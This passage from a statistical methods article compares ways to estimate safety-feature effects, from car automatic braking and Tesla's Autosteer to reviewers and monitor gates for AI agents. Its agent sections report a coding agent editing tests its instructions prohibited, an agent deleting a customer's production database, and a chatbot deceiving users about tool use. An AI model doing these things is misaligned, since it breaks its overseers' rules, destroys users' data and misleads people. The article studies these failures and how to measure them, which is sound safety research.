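| Striking crashes | 6,104 | 5,213 | |
| Struck crashes | 25,925 | 10,502 | |
| Striking crashes per billion miles | 91 | 220 | 0.42 |
| Struck crashes per billion miles | 388 | 443 | 0.88 |
| Striking crashes per struck crash | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Before adjustment, vehicles with automatic braking had 58% fewer striking crashes per mile. They also had 12% fewer struck crashes per mile, probably in part because they were newer, and newer vehicles crash less in general. Quasi-induced exposure removes the part of the difference that both types of crash share, which lowers the estimate to 53%.

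The researchers then adjusted both analyses for model year, state, calendar year and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet. The estimated reduction was 50% by mileage (95% interval 47% to 53%) and 48% by quasi-induced exposure (44% to 51%). The adjustment moved the second estimate by about 5 percentage points, so it was still needed even with a good comparison.

PARTS regards the close agreement as validation of quasi-induced exposure. But both estimates use the same striking crashes, so any difference between them comes only from how often the two groups of vehicles are struck per mile. If attentive drivers are more likely to buy automatic braking, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The mileage analysis is more prone to that error because odometer readings don't include the driver's age or sex. The larger study could adjust for both because crash reports include them, and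 its estimate of 49.1% is very similar.

After adjustment, vehicles with automatic braking had 6% fewer struck crashes per mile. The 95% interval was 1% to 10% when the researchers grouped similar vehicles and −3% to 14% when they analyzed vehicles individually. If automatic braking caused this reduction, quasi-induced exposure underestimates the benefit. Applying the 6% to the main dataset would change the estimate from 49% to 52%, and the wider interval would give a range of 48% to 56%. The published interval of 48.5% to 49.7% is much narrower because it reflects only chance variation, on the assumption that struck crashes are a perfect control.

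The 6% may instead arise because vehicles with automatic braking spend less time in heavy traffic. If so, their lower number of struck crashes correctly reflects lower exposure, and the original estimate needs no correction. The mileage data can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show where or when people drove.

An error of this size hardly matters for automatic braking. If the feature prevented no crashes, it would have to almost double struck crashes for this method to show a 49% reduction, and the mileage data rule that out. But for the lane features, a mismatch of about 5% between the control crashes and actual exposure could create or hide the whole effect. Struck crashes are also a less suitable control for these features. PARTS notes that vehicles run off the road disproportionately in rural areas with high speed limits, while struck crashes happen in traffic. The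 mileage data don't settle the question for lane keeping, because they give a 13% reduction with a wide interval, from −25% to 40%.

### Equipment, use and newer vehicles

The PARTS data show which features the manufacturer installed, but not whether they were on when the vehicle crashed. Suppose a lane-keeping system prevents 10% of road departures while it is on, and drivers leave it on for half of their driving. If the risk is otherwise the same, the estimated reduction is 5%. The 5% is the right number for a regulator deciding whether to require the equipment, since drivers would presumably go on switching it off, but an engineer who wants to know how well the system works needs the 10%.

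With records of the miles driven with a feature switched on, we could compare crash rates with and without it directly, but only if companies measure miles and crashes the same way in both cases. Consistent measurement was the issue in a dispute over Tesla's Autosteer.

About half of the model year 2019 vehicles in the crash data lacked automatic braking, but later model years contain too few such vehicles for a reliable comparison. PARTS therefore compares newer vehicles that have automatic braking with 2019 vehicles that don't. It then subtracts the trend it found across model years 2015 to 2019 among vehicles without automatic braking.

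For example, suppose the odds of a striking crash relative to a struck one fell by 3% with each model year among vehicles without automatic emergency braking. Over four years they would fall to 0.97⁴ = 0.885 of their original level. If the odds for 2023 vehicles with the feature are 0.45 times those for 2019 vehicles without it, the corrected ratio is 0.45 / 0.885 = 0.51. This assumes that the trend continued unchanged after 2019. If it slowed, the correction is too large and the estimate understates the feature's benefit. PARTS reports that the reduction in striking crashes rose from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023, and the 51.6% figure depends on this assumption.

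### Before and after

Chatbots and software agents rarely have an obvious equivalent of the struck crash. Codex may be an exception, because its automatic reviewer reviews only actions that reach outside the sandbox. Failures inside the sandbox could measure exposure, as long as review doesn't change how the agent behaves there.

A before-and-after comparison needs no control failures. The analyst divides a system's failure rate after the developer added a feature by its rate before. Each system serves as its own comparison, so any confounder that stays constant cancels out. The comparison assumes that the failure rate would have stayed the same without the feature.

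Failure rates often fall as developers fix bugs, even without a new safety feature. Suppose an operator's agents have 4.0 failures per 1,000 tasks in January, and the rate falls by 0.2 each month to 3.0 in June. The operator introduces action review in July. The rate is 2.3 that month and again falls by 0.2 each month, to 1.3 in December. The average rate is 3.5 for the first half of the year and 1.8 for the second, so the second-half average is 0.51 times the first.

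An interrupted time series corrects for the existing trend. The analyst fits a line to the months before the change and extends it to the months after. Here the line predicts 2.8 failures per 1,000 in July and 1.8 in December, an average of 2.3. The ratio of the observed average to the predicted average is 1.8 / 2.3 = 0.78, so review prevented about a fifth of failures, and the existing trend accounts for the rest of the decline.

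This design assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed in July. If the operator also moved to a new model that month, the drop from 2.8 to 2.3 may be due to the model, and more months of data on either side wouldn't help. AI developers also change models often enough to interrupt the trend. The ChatGPT data in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* cover four model deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly one every two months.

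The same data show how much failure rates can vary without a new release. OpenAI researchers tracked categories of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than it changed from one deployment to the next. The change between deployments was larger only for the categories with the largest variation. OpenAI also updated the model's standing instructions during these deployments, so the variation within each one isn't purely random. Still, an analyst who compared the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the release.

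### Staggered rollouts

If some customers get a feature before others, the customers still waiting show what would have happened without it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in their failure rate from the change among customers who got the feature. In this invented example, an operator gives everyone a new model on April 1 and turns on action review for half of its customers the same day.

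| Customers | Failures per 1,000 tasks in March | In April | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got review on April 1 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Still waiting | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The customers still waiting had a quarter fewer failures with the new model. If the model had the same proportional effect on the others, their rate would have fallen to 3.0 without review, so the rate ratio for review is 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5. A before-and-after comparison would have given 0.375 because it would have included the new model's improvement in the effect of review.

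The method's main assumption, called parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the feature. The groups may start at different levels, but the analyst has to decide whether "the same amount" means the same proportion or the same number of failures. If the new model prevented 0.5 failures per 1,000 in both groups, the customers with review would have had 3.5 per 1,000 without it, and the ratio is 0.43 instead of 0.5. The analyst can use earlier months to check which version fitted better then, but not to establish which one held in April.

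The assumption fails if the operator chose the first customers because their failures had just risen. Some of that rise was probably bad luck and would have disappeared in April anyway, so the estimated effect of review is too large. The assumption also fails if those customers received the new model first, because they then differ from the rest in both review and model. And if review in one customer's project protects code that a waiting customer shares, the waiting customer's failures fall too, and the estimate is too small.

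With more than two groups, the analyst has to choose the comparisons carefully. Suppose review cuts a customer's failures to 20% below their original level for the first three months and to 40% below it after that, as the customer refines its rules. One group starts review in March and another in June. In June, the second group's failure rate falls from 100% to 80% of its original level, while the first group's falls from 80% to 60%, a drop of a quarter. An analyst who uses the first group as the comparison divides 0.80 by 0.75 and gets 1.07, so review appears to raise failures by 7%.

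The usual regression for staggered rollouts gives each group and each month its own baseline. It also compares groups that just got the feature with groups that already had it, though its output doesn't show this. The analyst can avoid these comparisons by comparing each group only with groups that don't have the feature yet. Once every customer has it, no such group remains, so the analyst can't estimate the long-term effect from these data.

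### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares how often responses fell short of the company's guidelines before and after the changes, with the August 15 version as the baseline. It also gives the two versions' scores on sets of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations. The table shows those scores as failures.

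| Topic | Reduction in failure rate, real conversations | Failures in the test, old and new version | Reduction in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 73% and 8% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% and 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% and 3% | 94% |

The figures for real conversations are before-and-after comparisons without uncertainty intervals or underlying counts. OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers substantially.

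The assumption that nothing else changed doesn't hold. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Hotlines and reminders probably have little direct effect on whether a response meets the guidelines, but they may affect which conversations continue. Rerouting changes which model responds. A 65% reduction means the rate was multiplied by 0.35, which could be a factor of 0.5 from the update and 0.7 from everything else, or the reverse.

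The update also changed more than how the model handles distress. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable responses on a test about sexual exploitation rose from 78.5% to 91.0%, and the rate of made-up answers to factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. The figures therefore apply to a new version of the whole model, and an operator couldn't assume that adding the same safety training to another model would have the same effect.

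Users may have changed as well, but that can't explain the improvement in the test, because both versions responded to the same conversations. However, OpenAI built the new tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favors any new version. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of conversations, independently. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would fail every time and the second only 10% of the time.

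Clinicians also rated responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. Their ratings therefore don't confirm the improvement over the August version.

Williams and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a change in users could matter. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment and from an earlier model's, then compared the failure rates. Because the model was the same, any difference came from the conversations. The largest difference in any category was a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's reductions of 65% and 80% are factors of 2.9 and 5, so a change in users is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. It could explain a substantial part, although Williams and colleagues studied other models and mostly other kinds of failure.

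The combined changes therefore probably reduced failures, but the figures don't show by how much, or what any one change contributed. OpenAI says that later measurements may not be directly comparable to earlier ones because its guidelines and tools keep changing.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced another set of changes, including short notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results only from internal tests. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance" improved by 50%. Without the starting level, we can't convert this improvement into a rate ratio. If it means that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, failures fell by a third, but if they rose from 60% to 90%, failures fell by three quarters.

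A staggered rollout would have provided better evidence in both cases. In October 2025, OpenAI could have given the updated model to some users a few weeks before the others while introducing the hotlines, reminders and rerouting for everyone at once. The users still waiting would then have shown how much failures fell without the update.

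## The case for randomizing or replaying instead

An operator that controls its software can make a staggered rollout fairer by randomizing the order. It can also randomly turn the feature on or off for each task, or even each action.

Epidemiologists need adjustment methods partly because they can't randomly assign people to smoke. Operators of software agents rarely have this problem, since a feature like action review is often a setting that a program can switch on and off. Suppose the operator in the invented action-review example had tossed a coin to decide whether to review each of its 200,000 tasks. High-risk work would make up about half of each group, so the raw rates would be about 1.25 failures per 1,000 tasks with review and 2.5 without it. The ratio would be 0.5, with a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.62. The analyst wouldn't need to know which tasks were risky, because random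 assignment balances confounders whether or not they were recorded.

### A coin toss at every proposed action

An agent's run contains many points at which someone could step in. Sawarni and colleagues randomize at each of them:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software holds the call and records everything that has happened so far.
2. A coin toss decides whether a reviewer sees the call or the software executes it directly.
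3. The reviewer, a second model, approves the call, replaces it or asks the user for more information.
4. The agent carries on, and the software tosses a new coin at the next proposal.
5. At the end, the benchmark scores the whole run.

Recordings of ordinary runs can't replace this experiment. If nobody reviewed anything, the recordings don't show what the agent does after a reviewer replaces its call. If reviewers chose what to check, they may have stepped in mostly when a run was already going badly. That is hard to adjust for because a review changes what the agent proposes next, which affects the chances of both another review and failure. Randomizing whole runs would remove the confounding, but would show only the effect of reviewing everything, not which reviews matter.

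The three estimands differ in what happens after the review in question. In this invented example, an agent makes two proposals per task. In 20 of every 100 tasks, the first proposal contains an error that causes a failure unless it is caught. A review at either step always catches it.

| Estimand | Comparison | Failures prevented per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect with later reviews random | Review the first proposal or not, then toss a coin for the second | 10 |
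| Effect with no later review | Review the first proposal or not, and never the second | 20 |
| Gain of a whole policy | Review both proposals in every task, or neither | 20 |

The first effect is smaller because the second review, which is assigned by coin toss, would catch half of the errors anyway. Reviewing only the second proposal would also prevent 20 failures, so adding the separate effects of the two reviews gives 40, although doing both prevents only 20.

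To estimate the effect when later reviews are random, Sawarni and colleagues use AIPW with the known review probability of 0.5. The other two estimands are harder to estimate because few runs follow the relevant pattern of reviews. A run with ten proposals has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting no reviews, so an experiment with 2,280 such runs would contain about two unreviewed runs.

They therefore use a structural nested mean model, an equation for how much one review changes the outcome given features of the run so far, such as the proposed tool and earlier errors. A method called g-estimation fits the equation. It subtracts the estimated effects of later reviews from each run's outcome, then chooses the coefficients so that, once the current review's effect is also removed, what remains is unrelated to the current coin toss. The value of a policy follows from the fitted effects:

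value of the policy = average over all runs of { Y + sum over proposals of [π − A] × b }

Y is the run's outcome, and A is 1 if the coin selected the proposal for review and 0 if not. π is 1 if the policy would have reviewed the proposal and 0 if not, and b is the estimated effect of reviewing it when later reviews follow the policy. In the invented example, there are 5 failures per 100 tasks when coin tosses decide which proposals are reviewed. To get the failure rate under a policy of no review, the analyst adds the 10 failures that first reviews prevented and the 5 that second reviews prevented, which gives the correct total of 20. This works only if the equation for b is right. Randomization prevents a wrong model from biasing the estimate of the first estimand, but not the estimates of the other two.

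### Results on three benchmarks

Sawarni and colleagues ran the experiment on three existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Agent's work | Coin toss decides | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | Serving simulated customers of a shop | Review or direct execution | 2,280 per agent |
| ToolSandbox | Using a simulated phone | Review or direct execution | 3,096 per agent |
| ImpossibleBench | Coding, sometimes with contradictory tests | Harmful or neutral note after a failed attempt | 1,218 |

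In the first two, the agents used GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and GPT-6 Luna reviewed their calls. In the shop, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls improved task success for both calls that looked up information and calls that changed records. The intervals for the effect were above zero for order cancellations and item changes but included zero for payment changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had an average effect close to zero, although reviewing lookups of account details helped.

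The shop experiment also tested the equation for policy gains. The researchers ran each of nine policies 456 times, including one that reviewed every request for order details and nothing else. They also estimated each policy's gain from the 2,280 randomized runs. Both methods found a gain for all nine policies, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell within the model's 95% interval. The randomized runs were therefore a reasonably good substitute for more than 4,000 additional runs.

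The ToolSandbox results are better for suggesting what to test next than for deciding which calls to review. Reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised the score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). But the experiment covered 49 overlapping groups of calls, and two or three of their intervals would exclude zero by chance if review had no effect. The timestamp result has a p-value of about 0.02, far above the 0.001 that a correction for 49 tests would require. The researchers also settled the structure of their effect model after inspecting the data, and their intervals don't account for this. They recommend testing promising targets in new trials with the comparisons specified in advance.

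An experiment on ImpossibleBench randomized an attack instead of a protection. After each of its first five failed attempts, an agent using Qwen3.5 Flash was randomly given either a neutral note or one encouraging it to edit the tests, which its instructions prohibited. The harmful note raised the rate of rule violations by 5.7 percentage points (interval 2.3 to 9.2) when at least 80% of the tests passed, but by only 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when fewer than half did. Its effect was 9.4 points after the fifth failure and 3.3 points after the first, though the intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance. An operator could use such results to decide where a filter for malicious messages is most needed.

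### What logs can settle without new runs

An operator may also want to know what a stricter check would have done in runs it has already logged. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out when replaying the log can answer this. In their setup, a monitor (a second model) scores the risk of each tool call. A gate then uses the score to run the call, stop the run, or refuse the call and let the agent try again. Replay applies the new gate to the logged scores until it first acts differently from the old one. There are three possibilities:

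- If the new gate never acts differently, the logged outcome stands.
- If it stops the run, the operator has to declare what a stop counts as. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task, with any harm before the stop included and none after it.
- If it refuses a call and the run continues, the log can't show what the agent would have done next.

Replay compares each run with itself, so differences between tasks can't confound the result. It assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new gate. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its prompt, 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, more than replay had predicted.

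The log also has to record when harm happened. Suppose a gate would stop a run at its third call. It would prevent harm from the fourth call but not from the second, and we can't tell which case occurred if the log records only that there was harm. With 300 test runs and a record of harm at each step, Zhao and colleagues could certify that a stopping gate would allow harm in at most 6.4% of runs. Without the step-by-step record, the lowest upper limit they could certify was 15.9%.

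Testing a gate that refuses calls and lets the agent retry usually requires new runs. The researchers saved the state of the agent's environment before each high-scoring call. They restarted the blocked runs from those saved states and compared the results with live tests of two gates.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged runs in which the gate blocks a call | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rates compatible with the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
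| Estimate with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

They would approve a gate if they could show that it allowed harm in at most 25% of runs and that the agent completed at least 37% of tasks. The log alone wasn't enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, they rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, as they would have done after live tests. If they had treated every refusal as a stop, they would have wrongly approved gate 1. The reruns used half as many agent calls as the smallest live test that would have been enough for both decisions.

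Testing a gate with reruns can take fewer runs than testing it live, because only the runs whose outcome is undecided from the log need to be rerun. For gate 2, the log shows that 10.0% of runs are harmful, and another 35.1% are undecided. The gate meets the 25% limit if fewer than 43% of the undecided runs turn out harmful, and the actual share was about 17%. It takes far fewer runs to distinguish 17% from 43% than to distinguish an overall rate of 15.8% from 25%. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a test with a 5% chance of wrongly approving a gate and a 90% chance of rightly approving this one needs at least 15 reruns or 95 live runs. This assumes that reruns behave exactly like live runs. In all four of the paper's comparisons, the live harm rate was slightly higher than the rate estimated from reruns, by up to about 0.8 percentage points, which could matter for a gate close to its limit.

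Replay can't evaluate a new version of the agent's model if its actions differ from the logged ones starting at the first step. Zhao and colleagues tried a new model, and it reproduced none of 99 logged runs.

### Rebuilding incidents beside a control

Outsiders have no logs to replay, but they can rebuild an incident from public reports. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, treat each report as a causal claim and test it in two simulated environments. One contains the hazard that the report blames, and the other is identical except that the hazard is missing. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is:

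effect = probability of harm with the hazard − probability of harm without it

In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database, which was also used for development. In the rebuilt version of this incident, running the project's tests wipes that database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs.

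Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications of 96 incidents. Agents using five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. At least one run reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. That percentage is probably too high, because the researchers' software diagnosed, repaired and reran only the replications that failed. In a check where the builder worked without seeing the original build, the rate of harm was similar, at 11 of 30 runs compared with 11 of 33.

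A replication that produces no harm is still consistent with a substantial harm rate. If none of 15 runs produces harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 20%, and if none of 30 does, it is 11%.

The same setup can test a safety feature. Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, and harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. This second comparison separates the effect of the warning's content from the effect of an interruption. These results apply to situations already known to be dangerous. To predict failures in ordinary use, an operator would also need to know how often its agents encounter such hazards.

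### What was actually tested

An experiment measures the combined effect of everything that differs between its two conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models answering safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds, the software that organizes a model's prompts and calls. Across 60,112 evaluations, one scaffold, called map-reduce, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options. Changing the benchmark format alone could shift scores by 5 to 20 points, so the result doesn't show that splitting up work makes models less safe. Gringras writes that "the causal estimate belongs to the implemented package", which includes each scaffold's internal prompts.

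The average also combined opposite effects. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Action review also combines several design choices. In Sawarni and colleagues' shop experiment, the reviewer saw the conversation and the store's policy but couldn't look anything up in the database. A reviewer with database access, or a stronger agent, might give different results. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested fairly small models on benchmarks that leading models may already have mastered. Randomizing in deployment avoids these differences between test and use, but it puts real users at risk.

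### Ethics and rare failures

Many operators would object to switching off a protection at random. The objection is weaker if everyone keeps the existing safeguards and chance decides only who gets a new one. Suppose serious failures occur in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and review would halve that rate. A trial would need about 98,000 tasks, half of them with review, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. About 49 failures would occur without review and 25 with it. The trial would therefore prevent about 25 failures if no task had review before, but would cause about 25 if every task already had it, because half the tasks would lose it.

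Whether randomizing is acceptable also depends on how severe the failures are. Feng and colleagues consider an algorithm that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, and suggest that hospitals may be willing to randomize anti-nausea drugs because the condition isn't life-threatening. An operator might likewise randomize review of document edits but not of payments. The operator can also review more than half of the tasks. Reviewing a random 90% leaves few unprotected, but requires about 2.8 times as many tasks as an even split for the same precision.

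Randomized data aren't always more informative. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, randomizing treatment sped up detection of a rise in risk among treated patients but slowed it among untreated ones. The simulated doctors left more patients untreated than the randomized design did, so ordinary records contained more information about untreated patients.

Rare failures are the harder problem. The trial above needs about 73 failures however rare they are, so at a rate of 1 in a million tasks it would need 98 million tasks. Operators can instead test the feature where failures are common. In rebuilt incidents with a harm rate of 25%, about 300 runs would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. However, the resulting estimate covers a narrower set of situations, and the feature may work differently against hazards that nobody has reported yet.

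### Shared systems and models that keep changing

Randomizing single tasks doesn't prevent spillover between agents. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a second agent continued working in the workspace a first agent had left. The second agent caused harm in 11.5% of these runs, compared with 17.8% when they tested it alone in a clean workspace.

A cluster trial deals with spillover by randomizing whole groups, such as codebases or hospitals. It needs more data than one that randomizes individual tasks, because outcomes within a group resemble each other. If each codebase has 50 tasks whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many tasks.

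A stepped-wedge trial eventually gives every group the feature and randomizes only the order. An operator that can add only a few teams each month has to make some wait anyway, so randomizing the order doesn't slow the rollout. *TUTORIAL* (2026), a conference presentation on trials of clinical AI, covers both designs.

Developers may replace a model before a trial of it ends. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose reusing data from earlier trials to reduce the cost of new ones. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, go further and calculate bounds on the effect of a model that no trial has included. They start from a cluster trial in which some hospitals used an earlier model and others used none, and make three main assumptions:

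- For the same output, such as an alert, a more accurate model leads to outcomes at least as good, because clinicians have more reason to trust it.
- When a model gives a neutral output, such as no alert, clinicians act as if there were no model.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose the trial's model warned about patients with a risk score above 60, and a more accurate model warns only above 70. For every patient, the trial covered the output that the new model gives. The hospitals without a model show how patients between 60 and 70 fare without a warning. The trial therefore gives a lower limit on survival with the new model.

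The bounds are much less useful if a new model warns about patients who never got a warning in the trial. Those patients' survival could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so if they make up 10% of all patients, they alone add 10 percentage points to the width of the bounds. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulations that the bounds are more informative if we also assume that a correct prediction leads to outcomes no worse than an incorrect one.

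Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in the original trial. Because the models give some patients different outputs, the trial covers more of the outputs that the next version might give. The trial can also disprove the assumption that greater accuracy always helps. If patients do worse with the more accurate of two models in cases where both gave the same output, the assumption is false and the bounds that rely on it are invalid.

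## Are failures and use counted the same way with and without the feature?

Randomizing a safety feature makes the two groups of tasks alike, but it doesn't make the counts right. If an operator learns about failures partly from the feature itself, for example from a reviewer's log of dangerous commands, even a perfectly randomized trial will record failures unevenly. No estimator repairs this, because they all take the recorded failures and the recorded use as given. The ratio in the records depends on four shares:

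recorded ratio = true ratio × (share of failures recorded with the feature / share recorded without it) ÷ (share of use recorded with the feature / share recorded without it)

An operator that misses some failures still gets the right ratio if it misses the same share in both groups, such as 40%, but not if it misses 40% in one group and 10% in the other.

### The Autosteer dispute

Autosteer is the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps a car centered in its lane while the driver supervises. After a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 with Autopilot on, NHTSA investigated 43,781 Teslas from model years 2014 to 2016. It closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2017). Many of the cars had received Autosteer through a software update after purchase, so NHTSA also compared the rate of airbag-deployment crashes before and after installation, and reported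 that it fell by almost 40%.

NHTSA didn't publish the counts behind this figure. A data analysis company requested them in February 2017, sued that June and received them in November 2018. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation. There were 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterward (0.81 per million miles).

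NHTSA needed each car's mileage at installation to separate the miles driven before it from those driven after. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it, and many of these readings were missing.

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles counted after (millions) |
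|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

(Another 135 cars had other combinations, with five crashes, all after installation.)

When there was a gap between a car's mileage readings before and after Autosteer was installed, NHTSA left out the miles driven in that gap. These came to about 59 million, 2.6 times the miles it counted before installation for the same cars. For cars with only the later reading, it counted 15 crashes before installation but none of the miles driven before then. It treated cars with neither reading as sold with Autosteer, although three of them had crashes recorded as happening before installation.

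These omissions inflate the earlier crash rate much more than the later one. The next table starts with NHTSA's calculation, then shows the results of excluding the 18 crashes without corresponding miles and dividing the gap in different ways.

| Calculation | Crashes per million miles before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's | 1.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Without the 18 crashes | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
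| Same, with half of the gap miles on each side | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Same, with all gap miles before installation | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.48 |
| Same, with all gap miles after installation | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Splitting the gap miles evenly eliminates the whole reduction. The even split is only a guess, and Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gap miles were concentrated among cars with few recorded miles before installation. But the data are compatible with anything from a 38% fall to a 48% rise, so they can't support the claimed 40% reduction.

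### Is the reanalysis right about the rise?

Only the 5,714 cars with identical readings have complete mileage. Their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. With 32 and 64 crashes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rates is 1.04 to 2.43, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

Tesla objected that the reanalysis had dismissed the data from all the other cars, according to Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*. The cars it kept are 13% of the total but account for 32% of the miles that NHTSA counted, and 65% of those before installation. Nobody has explained why these cars had exact readings and others didn't, which is a more serious problem. If the reason is related to how or where people drove, the result may not apply to the other cars. Tesla also said that the reanalysis covered only about 0.5% of the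 miles its cars had driven by 2019, but NHTSA's figure came from the same early data, so this objection doesn't support it.

Selection could also have created the rise. A car scrapped after a crash in early 2015 never received Autosteer, so it isn't in the data, but a car scrapped after installation is. The earlier crash rate is therefore too low. If 37% of airbag crashes before installation destroyed the car, adding the missing crashes would make the two rates equal. Quality Control Systems Corp. raises this possibility and finds it remarkable that 83 of the 86 cars with earlier crashes went on to drive with Autosteer. We would expect this if the data include only cars that survived.

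The company also fitted a regression of crashes on Autosteer and mileage, which gave an odds ratio of 2.4 (95% interval 1.57 to 3.8). In that regression, cars that drove more miles were less likely to crash. More driving is unlikely to prevent crashes, but as the company points out, a crash can keep a car off the road and so reduce its mileage. Twice as many cars crashed after installation as before, and the cars drove 26% farther. Adjusting for the extra miles should lower the ratio from 2.0 to about 1.6, but the regression raised it to 2.4, so the simple rates are more believable.

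The reanalysis is a convincing criticism of NHTSA's number but weak evidence that Autosteer causes crashes. The company itself says it can't judge how trustworthy the data are. It also notes that some of the earlier miles came before Tesla had enabled automatic braking and collision warnings, which would make Autosteer look better. It cites a separate study of insurance claims that found 13% fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled but no significant effect on claims for injuries or damage to others' property.

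By May 2018, NHTSA had backed away from its own figure. Insurance Journal (2018) quotes the agency calling it a "cursory comparison" that didn't assess whether Autosteer was on or how effective it was. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal it was a back-of-the-envelope calculation that had probably taken on more significance than anyone intended.

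### Which denominator?

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He thinks autonomous vehicles largely escape it because companies record miles. The Autosteer case involved driver assistance rather than driverless cars, but it shows that having an odometer in every car isn't enough. An analyst also has to know which miles belong on which side of the comparison. (PARTS avoided this difficulty because carmakers had fitted automatic braking at the factory.)

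In healthcare, Santoro considers three denominators: model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active. Each gives a different rate for the same harms. Hospitals could count the decisions if their records marked which ones were AI-assisted, but most records don't.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison, because a safety feature may change one denominator but not another. Suppose a diagnostic program makes 10,000 recommendations about 4,000 patients, and 20 patients are harmed. The hospital then adds a filter that withholds the least certain half of the recommendations. For the next 4,000 patients, the program issues 5,000 recommendations, and 12 patients are harmed. The number of patients harmed falls from 5 to 3 per 1,000 patients but rises from 2 to 2.4 per 1,000 recommendations.

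| Denominator | Harms per 1,000 without the filter | With the filter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Patients | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The filter prevented harm, so the second row is the useful one. Patients are the better denominator here because the filter can't change how many arrive. Action review creates the opposite error. An agent that tries again after a refusal makes more tool calls, so failures per call can fall while failures per task stay the same. An operator should divide failures by the number of tasks users assigned.

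### Press reports and mandatory reports

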